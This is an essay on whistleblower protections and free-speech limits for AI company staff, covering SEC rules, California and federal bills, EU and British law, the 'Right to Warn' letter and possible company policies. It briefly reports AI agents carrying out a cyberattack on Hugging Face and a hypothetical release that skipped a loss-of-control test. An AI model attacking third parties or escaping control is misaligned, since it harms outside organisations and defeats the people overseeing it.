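The SEC's Rule 21F-17 forbids impeding anyone from contacting the agency's staff about a possible breach of securities law, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The SEC first used the rule in 2015, against KBR, an engineering contractor that had made witnesses in internal investigations sign a warning not to discuss the investigations without the legal department's approval. KBR paid $130,000, although the SEC knew of nobody the warning had silenced.

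The rule also applies to private companies, which OpenAI was in July 2024. That month, The Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had sent the SEC a complaint about OpenAI's employment, severance and confidentiality agreements. They alleged that the non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC. They also said that staff had to get the company's permission before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and had to give up any reward for doing so. The SEC can pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects when penalties exceed $1 million.

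OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' rights to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit papers. The SEC is not known to have acted publicly on the complaint. If the whistleblowers described the agreements accurately, they had a strong case, because the SEC has punished companies over similar wording without proof that the wording stopped anyone from reporting.

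The rule covers reports of possible securities violations, not safety concerns in general. An employee who tells the SEC that the company lied to investors about its safety tests may be reporting a securities violation, but one who says that AI might kill everyone is not. Anthropic is now a listed company, so the Sarbanes-Oxley Act also protects its employees when they report suspected fraud against shareholders to a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress.

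### Bills in Congress

No federal law specifically protects AI whistleblowers. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would protect reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, prefer this test to SB 53's threshold of catastrophic risk. They point out that federal whistleblower law has used it for decades and that courts have not required a catastrophe. A credible danger of killing ten people could meet the test.

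According to Legisletter's *S. 1792* (2025), the bill would let employees take a warning to Congress, the Justice Department or their boss, and those who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back with double back pay. The bill would not protect a post on X. AIWI, a whistleblower support group, wants Congress to add protection for public disclosure when other reports have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is serious and imminent. It also wants a ban on impeding reports, modelled on the SEC's rule.

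The bill was still in the Senate's health and labour committee in June 2026, more than a year after Grassley introduced it. Twenty-two groups wrote to the Senate Judiciary Committee's chairman in support, according to that committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Neither version appears to have become law. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill not passed by then.

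Whistleblower protection has been easy to drop from broader AI bills. In June 2026, two House members, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, released a draft of the Great American AI Act that included it. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft would also have restricted state AI laws for three years. The LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace* describes the whistleblower section as the draft's best-thought-out part, because it covered the whole industry and employees could not sign the rights away. The FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, left out whistleblower protection.

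After the security incidents and dismissals of the summer and autumn, lawmakers produced stronger proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three that were before Congress in early December: a revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the bipartisan draft SAFE AI Act. All three would create a new regulator to evaluate advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, and none would override stronger state laws.

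These bills could help whistleblowers even without rules on retaliation. If federal law required a safety test, skipping it would break that law, and any employee in California could report the violation under section 1102.5. The SAFE draft would also place government evaluators inside AI companies, so a worried engineer might be able to speak to an official on site. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to come into effect.

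### Public disclosure in Europe

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 sometimes protects people who go straight to the public. They must have reasonable grounds to believe that their information is true and reveals a breach of the EU laws it covers. They must also meet one of these conditions:

1. They first reported to an outside authority, with or without telling their employer, and nobody took appropriate action in time. The limit is normally three months, or six in some cases.
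2. They reasonably believe that the breach may pose an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage.
3. They reasonably believe that reporting to the authority would bring retaliation or achieve little, for example because the company might destroy the evidence.

The directive covers former employees, contractors and job applicants as well as current staff. If an employer punishes someone who has made a protected report, courts presume that the report was the reason unless the employer proves otherwise. Each member state had to write these rules into its own law, so the details vary.

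Since 2 August 2026 the directive has applied to breaches of the EU's AI Act. The Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. In November 2025 the European Commission opened an online channel for confidential reports to its AI Office.

The directive protects people who disclose information about a breach. A researcher in Dublin who posts only an estimate of the probability of human extinction is therefore no better protected than one in San Francisco, even though extinction would be irreversible damage. A researcher who posts evidence that a company released a dangerous model without the evaluation that the AI Act requires has a much stronger claim to protection.

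The European Court of Human Rights, which is not an EU court, protects a wider range of subjects. Raphaël Halet worked for the accounting firm PwC in Luxembourg and gave a journalist 16 confidential documents about the tax affairs of multinational companies. The companies' arrangements were legal, and a Luxembourg court fined him €1,000 for the leak. In *Halet v Luxembourg* (2023), the court's Grand Chamber ruled by 12 votes to 5 that the conviction violated his freedom of expression. It weighed six criteria:

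- whether he had other effective channels for the disclosure
- the public interest in the information
- whether it was authentic
- the harm to the employer
- whether he acted in good faith
- how severe the punishment was

The court accepted that the public interest can cover lawful but objectionable conduct as well as illegal acts, and even information that contributes to a debate about whether something harms the public. This breadth is relevant to AI because much of what worries researchers is legal. A document showing that a company's leaders privately put the risk of extinction at 30% while telling the public it was negligible could meet the public-interest criterion. An employee's own estimate reveals no such inside information, and ordinary free-speech law fits it better. The judgment binds governments, so an employee could not sue OpenAI in Strasbourg, but national courts have to take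 the judgment into account.

Google DeepMind's London staff are covered by British whistleblower law, which can protect public disclosures under strict conditions. Workers generally must have told their employer or the right regulator first, or fear retaliation or a cover-up, and going public must be reasonable in the circumstances. Protected information includes information that tends to show that somebody's health or safety is "likely to be endangered". In *Kraus v Penna* (2003), the appeal tribunal interpreted "likely" in another category of protected information as more probable than not. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 10% would seem to fall well short of that. They could argue that a 10% risk already endangers people, just as a bridge with a 10% chance of collapsing would be unsafe.

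### A skipped safety test

Suppose a safety tester at a large AI company posts on X: "We promised to test this model for its ability to escape our control before release. We released it without running the test." She has seen the release records, and her claim is true. The table shows how each law would probably treat her post, and what would change if she sent the same facts to a regulator. The European rows assume that she works in Europe.

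| Law | Post on X | Report to a regulator |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Not protected | Protected, if the test was in the company's published framework |
| Section 1102.5 | Not protected | Protected on the same condition, even if she worked in billing |
| Federal securities law | Not protected | Protected if she tells the SEC that the company may have misled investors |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, if passed | Not protected | Protected if the untested model poses a substantial and specific danger |
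| EU directive | Protected only if she meets a condition for going public | Protected, if the AI Act required the test |
| *Halet* | Perhaps protected, depending on the six criteria | Easier to defend, since she used a confidential channel |
| British law | Perhaps protected, if going public was reasonable | Probably protected, but which regulator is the right one is unclear |

In California, much depends on where the company made the promise. If it was in the published framework, releasing the model without the test probably broke SB 53. If a manager made the promise at a staff meeting, breaking it may be legal. The company could also have removed the test from its framework before the release, though it would have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days. The framework has to cover only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so skipping a test on a smaller model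 might not break the law.

The post may also breach confidentiality, which gives the company an ordinary reason to dismiss her. Outsiders can make similar accusations without that risk. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had promised, including for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). An OpenAI employee who posted the same accusation with internal evidence could have lost their job.

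Reporting to the attorney general protects the employee, but the public may not learn what she reported. SB 53 exempts such reports from California's public records law, though the attorney general can pass them to the legislature, the governor or the federal government. She might therefore be tempted to report her concerns first and post them publicly soon after.

If the company then dismissed her, it would say that the post was its only reason. Once she showed that her report had contributed to the dismissal, the company would need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her for the post alone. Previous dismissals over similar posts would support its case. Anthropic might struggle to argue that it objected to criticism, because it tolerated Hubinger's post, but his post, unlike hers, did not reveal that the company had skipped a particular test.

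### Cases so far

No lawsuit under SB 53's whistleblower rules has become public. Devin Kim's suit against xAI concerns a dismissal in September 2025, more than three months before those rules took effect. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) quotes his claim that neglecting safety "virtually guaranteed" unlawful acts. That wording links his safety concerns to breaches of the law, as section 1102.5 requires. But xAI may argue that the section does not cover breaches an employee only predicts.

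California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the cyberattack its AI agents carried out on Hugging Face. The case relies on unfair competition and public nuisance law, not a whistleblower claim. But the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* shows why the state would want reports from insiders. It alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", some blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages.

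Some employees may already have used SB 53 without anyone outside the attorney general's office knowing. From January 2027 the attorney general must publish an annual report with anonymised totals of the disclosures the office has reviewed.

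## What limits on staff speech can be justified?

US law lets AI companies punish staff for most opinions, but that doesn't make it right. The easiest limits to defend are those that keep dangerous information secret and stop staff from appearing to speak for the company. Limits on opinion are much harder to defend, because the public has good reason to want to know what the people building AI believe, especially if it would hate those beliefs. The difficult case is an employee whose opinion conflicts with the purpose of their job.

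### The case for wide freedom

In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that silencing an opinion harms the people who would have heard it. They lose the chance to correct a mistake if the opinion is true, and even if it is false, people who never have to defend their own belief forget the reasons for it. Most people who reject the AI succession view have never had to explain why humans should matter more than cleverer machines. A good explanation would help anyone deciding how much power to give AI systems, and arguing with the view's supporters is one way to find it.

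Mill wrote that public disapproval can silence people who depend on a wage as effectively as law, and that they might "as well be imprisoned, as excluded from the means of earning their bread". A dismissed AI researcher is unlikely to go hungry, but many stand to lose valuable shares that they have not yet earned. A foreign researcher on a common type of US work visa also usually has 60 days to find another employer or leave the country.

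Mill's argument shows that somebody should be free to defend an unpopular view, but it doesn't show that every employer must keep employing that person. Richard Sutton and Daniel Faggella already argue for AI succession in public, so the philosophical debate would lose little if an xAI engineer who agreed with them kept quiet. But the public would not know that someone inside xAI held that view.

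The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson makes a different argument, about power, in *Private Government* (2017). She thinks a government exists wherever some people can give others orders and punish them for disobeying, and that it is private if the people under it have no say in how it works. Most American workplaces fit this description. Employers' power also extends outside working hours, since an at-will employer can dismiss someone over a post they wrote at home. Anderson rejects the usual reply that workers can quit, because Mussolini was still a dictator even though Italians could emigrate.

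AI researchers have some protection from this power because rival companies compete to hire them. But few companies build the most advanced AI, and someone dismissed for welcoming the replacement of humans by AI may find that none of the others will hire them. Anderson's remedies include fair procedures, a voice for workers, and rights that no boss can override. A company could adopt the procedures without promising to tolerate every opinion. It could publish its speech rules, give written reasons for a dismissal, and let someone outside the employee's chain of command hear an appeal.

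The public interest is a stronger argument for letting staff speak freely at AI companies than at most others, because a few private firms are making decisions that could affect everyone. These firms don't always volunteer bad news. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch et al., 2026) points out that OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face only after Hugging Face had announced the breach. OpenAI kept another incident quiet for weeks, until outside investigators found it.

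Companies have stronger reasons to keep facts secret than to keep staff opinions secret. Even without the facts, outsiders can learn from an opinion how an informed person weighs them. If most of a company's safety team thought its next model was too dangerous to release, that would be worth knowing even without the test results.

### The employer's case

People are also free to choose whom they work with. A vegan charity could reasonably dismiss a campaigner who spent his evenings promoting beef. OpenAI's charter commits it to ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, so it could make a similar case for dismissing an employee who would be content for humanity to disappear. This argument is more convincing for a small group that people join because of its beliefs than for a company that hires thousands of people mainly for their skills. It also doesn't justify dismissing an engineer who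 says that the company is betraying its own charter.

Companies can also appeal to loyalty. US law requires employees to be loyal in their work, but this mostly means that they may not secretly compete with their employer, take bribes or misuse its secrets, and it does not oblige them to admire the company. Ronald Duska, a business ethicist, argued in the 1980s that companies are not proper objects of loyalty because they keep workers only as long as doing so is profitable. Even if he went too far, an employer free to dismiss people without a reason is in a poor position to demand devotion. It is still fair to expect employees to tell managers about a problem the managers could fix before making it public.

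The economist Tyler Cowen, replying to Anderson in the same book, argued that firms sometimes punish offensive posts to protect other workers. Workers need to be able to speak frankly in a meeting without having their words posted on X, and they should not have to put up with personal insults. But they have a much weaker claim to be protected from opinions they dislike about humanity's future.

The employer's best argument for restricting staff speech is the danger of revealing sensitive information. A researcher who posts a method for getting a model to help with a biological weapon, or details of an unrepaired security flaw, cannot take it back, however good the motive. This is a reason to restrict what information staff disclose, but it does not justify punishing someone for saying that AI will probably kill everyone, or that it would be fine if it did.

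### The chilling effect in numbers

Suppose an AI company employs 100 researchers, 30 of whom hold an unpopular view. (All the numbers here are invented.) If they can speak safely, half of the 30 voice the view, and outsiders hear it from 15 people. If they can't, one in ten of them speaks, and outsiders hear it from three.

An outsider who assumes that half of the people with the view would mention it will conclude, in the second case, that six researchers hold it, when 30 still do. If half of the other 70 researchers speak up for the popular view in both cases, the unpopular view has 30% of the speakers when speech is safe and about 8% when it is not. If each of the 30 decides independently, there is also about a 4% chance in the second case that none of them will speak.

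Nobody knows what fraction of staff at any AI company dare to voice their views, so outsiders can't tell from the number who speak how many agree with them. If outsiders knew that only one in ten dared to speak, they could infer from three speakers that thirty people held the view.

The three who speak may also be unusual. They might be rich, about to leave, or indifferent to what others think of them. If a company frightens its more polite staff into silence, its rudest employee may end up speaking for everyone who shares the view.

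People can misjudge what others privately think. In *Misperceived Social Norms*, Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) surveyed about 500 young married men in Saudi Arabia. Privately, 87% thought that women should be free to work outside the home, but most underestimated how many others agreed.

If staff hide the view that AI may cause extinction, lawmakers may do too little about the danger. If they hide the view that AI should replace us, the public may believe that almost nobody building AI thinks so, though Andrew Critch's guess that 10% or more do could be right. Fear of dismissal may stop researchers from stating this view, but they would still hold it, so people who find it repellent have their own reason to oppose silencing it.

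### Evidence of self-censorship

There is no good public estimate of how many AI researchers keep their views to themselves. The Whistleblowing International Network's *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* mentions anonymous surveys in which AI employees feared retaliation, but in terms too general to show how many. AIWI has invited staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta to answer an anonymous survey, but does not appear to have published the results.

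Individual accounts suggest that fear of dismissal is only one reason people stay quiet. Beth Barnes, who worked at OpenAI before founding METR, wrote in a 2024 statement reproduced by thezvi that she and many other researchers had felt unable to criticise AI companies honestly except among a few trusted people. She blamed confidentiality agreements and the companies' informal power, which they could use in ways ranging from collaborating less with a critic to making life harder for the critic's colleagues. She added that many researchers prefer to be neutral experts rather than campaigners. That preference is their own choice, so no change in company policy would remove it.

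Employees may also stay quiet to keep their influence inside the company. Jeremie Harris, who co-wrote a report on AI risk for the US government, told TIME in 2024 that many of the worried people his team heard from expected to lose their say in key decisions if they went public. An employee can reasonably decide that keeping enough influence to get one more safety test run is worth more than posting about their concerns.

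A few people have said that the terms of their agreements kept them silent. Jeremy Schlatter, a former OpenAI employee, wanted to say publicly that the company had released him from his promise not to criticise it. He then noticed that he was still obliged not to reveal that the promise had existed, so he said nothing until OpenAI gave him permission.

Two Google DeepMind employees who described their contracts' ban on criticism to The Washington Post stayed anonymous because they feared retaliation, according to International Business Times' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026). Wilkins (2026), in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced*, quotes one of them, who thought the ban was meant "to basically intimidate people" even if Google could not enforce it. But Radar Digital reports that other staff checked their contracts only after Sofia Liguori, an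 engineer who had left over Google's military work, defied the ban in a BBC interview, so a clause they had forgotten cannot have been what kept them quiet before then.

There is also evidence that staff are not generally silent. Korbak, Wang and Balesni report in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that 394 OpenAI employees signed "Pacing the Frontier". International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026) describes employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google joining public campaigns on AI policy. But signing a letter that your own executives also signed takes less courage than criticising them.

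Canadian government scientists may be the best comparison, because in the early 2010s they needed official approval to speak to journalists. In a 2013 survey by their union, 90% of the 4,069 respondents said they could not speak freely to the media about their work, and 86% thought they would face censure or retaliation if they publicly criticised a departmental decision that could harm health, safety or the environment. A new government relaxed the rules in 2015, and in the union's 2017 survey of about 3,000 scientists, 53% still said they could not speak freely to the media. The results may exaggerate the fear, because the union opposed the restrictions and only about a quarter of the scientists it contacted in 2013 replied. The fall from 90% to 53% still suggests that rules make a difference, and that caution can continue after they are relaxed.

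Private-sector employees hold back too. In the Cato Institute's 2020 survey of 2,000 Americans, 32% of those with jobs worried about losing work or career opportunities if their political opinions became known. The figure was 44% among people with postgraduate degrees, the group most like AI researchers. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 employees in several industries for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), and 85% could recall feeling unable to raise an important problem with a boss.

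### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter that dealt with some of these fears. In it, Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. They would not make or enforce agreements that ban criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with money that people had already earned.
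2. They would provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. They would support a culture of open criticism, in which staff could raise concerns about risks in public so long as they protected trade secrets.
4. They would not retaliate against people who publicly shared confidential information about risks after other processes had failed.

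Under the fourth principle, staff could go public until an adequate anonymous process existed, and would then have to use that process first. Six of the 13 signatories were anonymous, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee to sign by name, and he said he had nothing to warn about.

The letter covers only "risk-related" concerns. It would protect a researcher who said that AI might replace humanity and that this would be terrible, but not one who said that it would be good.

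Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) complained that the signatories offered few details. Kokotajlo's only specific allegation in that day's New York Times was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Platformer accepted that confidentiality agreements might be the reason. If so, freedom to state opinions is not enough, because people will dismiss a warning that comes without evidence.

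Joshua Achiam of OpenAI thought the fourth principle would give safety staff "carte blanche" to disclose confidential information on their own judgement, which he called "obviously crazy". He supported whistleblower protection in some form, but wanted a narrower policy that covered discussion of risk without confidential material. He also predicted that product teams would stop inviting safety staff to sensitive meetings if they might later publicise what they heard, which could leave safety researchers less informed.

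Amanda Askell of Anthropic replied that colleagues had asked for her ethical concerns before launches because they trusted her to be reasonable, even though they knew she might cause a delay. That answers Achiam's worry about objections raised internally, but not his worry about leaks. Jacob Hilton, one of the signatories, argued that the public cannot check whether a company keeps its safety promises unless its employees can speak out. Otherwise, an employee who found a broken promise could report it only to the company.

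In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, Saunders gives examples of what the signatories wanted. It would be acceptable for an employee to report a concern anonymously, get no answer by a 30-day deadline, and then tell a journalist as little confidential information as possible. An employee who ignored a working process and posted a rant containing trade secrets would get no protection.

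"Carte blanche" was an exaggeration, but Achiam had found a real gap in the letter, which did not say who decides whether a company's process is adequate. An employee who distrusts the process could call it inadequate and go public the same day. A regulator or an independent organisation could decide the question by certifying processes in advance.

thezvi proposed a compromise. He supported the first three principles but thought the fourth went too far, and doubted that anybody would believe a promise not to retaliate. In his view, a company might still dismiss someone who revealed secrets in an emergency, but it should not sue them or stop other firms from hiring them. The threat of dismissal would discourage trivial leaks. It would also make speaking out much easier for a researcher with millions in the bank than for a new recruit.

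### Which companies have adopted the principles

OpenAI and Anthropic have largely adopted the first principle. OpenAI had released most former staff from its ban on criticism shortly before the letter, and Anthropic promised that July not to enforce its own clauses against people who raised safety concerns. Google DeepMind has partly adopted it, since its new contracts no longer ban criticism by former staff, but its old ones still do. Meta has acted against it by enforcing its agreement with Sarah Wynn-Williams.

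Several companies have adopted parts of the second. When the letter appeared, OpenAI told Axios that it already had an anonymous hotline. AIWI says that Anthropic collects anonymous reports through an outside company's software, but that the reports go to Anthropic's own executives. The Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google full marks for telling staff about their right to approach outside authorities. California's SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed, now requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel. But no leading company is known to send staff concerns to an independent technical organisation as well. Saunders wanted such an organisation to receive them because it could warn the public that employees had raised serious concerns without revealing the details.

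AIWI cites figures that show why an outside route matters. The SEC's documented retaliation cases involved people who had first reported internally 95% of the time. This is less alarming given that about 75% of successful SEC whistleblowers reported internally first, and that a company can hardly retaliate against someone if it doesn't know they made a report.

Outsiders can't easily check whether a company follows the third principle. A company like the one Saunders imagined, which invites frank posts about its safety work and then quietly reprimands anyone who writes a negative one, would look admirably open from outside. Anthropic acted consistently with the principle in September 2026, when it apparently took no action against Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, but no leading company is known to have promised in writing that staff may criticise it in public.

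No leading company is known to have accepted the fourth. OpenAI's current policy treats unauthorised leaks to the media as misconduct. METR (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. According to the code's safety chapter, one sign of a healthy company culture is that the company doesn't retaliate against people who tell the authorities about serious risks. This is weaker than a promise not to retaliate, and it doesn't cover people who tell the public.

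### Five policies and two hard cases

Suppose the head of a team that tests models for dangerous behaviour posts, "If AI replaces us and has better lives than we did, I'll be glad." An engineer at the same company posts, "My employer is being reckless." Neither post reveals a secret or insults a particular person. The table shows what would happen to each employee under five possible policies.

| Policy | Safety lead who welcomes replacement | Engineer who calls the company reckless |
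|---|---|---|
| Ban on public comment | Breaks the rule | Breaks the rule |
| Prior approval | The company would probably refuse | The company would almost certainly refuse |
| Personal-capacity disclaimer | May post with a disclaimer | May post with a disclaimer |
| All opinions protected, facts kept secret | May post | May post, but not the evidence |
| Limits only for certain roles | Probably breaks the rule | May post |

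A ban on all public comment is easy to understand and treats the two alike, but only by silencing both. It also hides the safety lead's opinion from the company, which has the most reason to know it. A ban can make sense for a short time and on a narrow subject, such as a security breach that engineers are still repairing.

Prior approval lets the company judge criticism of itself. It also undermines the claim that staff are speaking for themselves, because readers may reasonably assume the company agrees with whatever its press office approves. Review is useful for technical papers, but reviewers should look only for secrets and dangerous details, and should have a deadline. Former CIA officers must submit their manuscripts to the agency, which may remove classified information but not criticism. The same rule could be enough for an AI company.

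Adding a disclaimer takes almost no effort and shows honest readers that an employee isn't speaking for the company. The company could still punish the employee for an opinion it dislikes, so if it requires disclaimers, it should also say that it won't punish staff for the opinions that follow them.

Protecting all opinions while keeping facts secret is the best general rule of the five. It allows the engineer's post, although readers will suspect that she has seen something alarming, and the company can answer her in public. But "facts" can cover nearly everything. Saunders separates trade secrets, which would help a competitor copy the technology, from other non-public information. If managers openly say at work that they don't care whether their AI makes fair decisions, an employee who repeats this reveals nothing about how the system works. A good rule would keep trade secrets and dangerous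 details confidential, and give staff more freedom to describe how the company handles risk. The company could still discipline staff for personal abuse, whatever opinion came with it.

Role-based limits have precedents. Judges avoid commenting on cases before them, and US law bars FBI employees from campaigning for political parties even when off duty. At an AI company, such limits suit executives and press officers, because people reasonably take their words as the company's. The limits are much less useful for a safety lead. If a safety lead's opinion makes them likely to overlook a dangerous result, they will be just as likely to overlook it after the company tells them to stop posting.

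### Can one rule treat both alike?

A single rule on speech can be justified for both a safety lead and an engineer. Neither should be punished just for posting publicly about AI's future, but either should lose that protection if they reveal how to get round a model's safeguards.

The safety lead's job is a separate matter. A hospital would not keep a head of patient safety who said he would be glad if the patients died and healthier people took their beds, and it would not wait for a death before moving him. An AI company could likewise move its safety lead before anything goes wrong, because a failure in his work might be impossible to reverse. It should first ask him what he meant. He may think only that it would be no tragedy if humanity died out peacefully in 10,000 years, which has little bearing on the safety tests he runs now. If he would accept the deaths of people alive today,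 the company is right to take him off safety work.

The engineer's post gives no such reason to move her. Someone who thinks the company is careless is likely to be more careful in her own work, and if she is wrong about the company, her managers can show her why.

A company that questions a safety lead for welcoming humanity's replacement by AI can check its motives by asking whether it would also question one who posts that extinction is a fantasy and that testing for it wastes time. Both have a reason to be lax. If the company would question only the first, it is probably more worried about embarrassment than about safety.

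Reassigning staff because of their beliefs will teach others to hide theirs, even if nobody loses pay. So the company still needs a second person to check important safety tests, including those run by staff whose opinions raise no concern.
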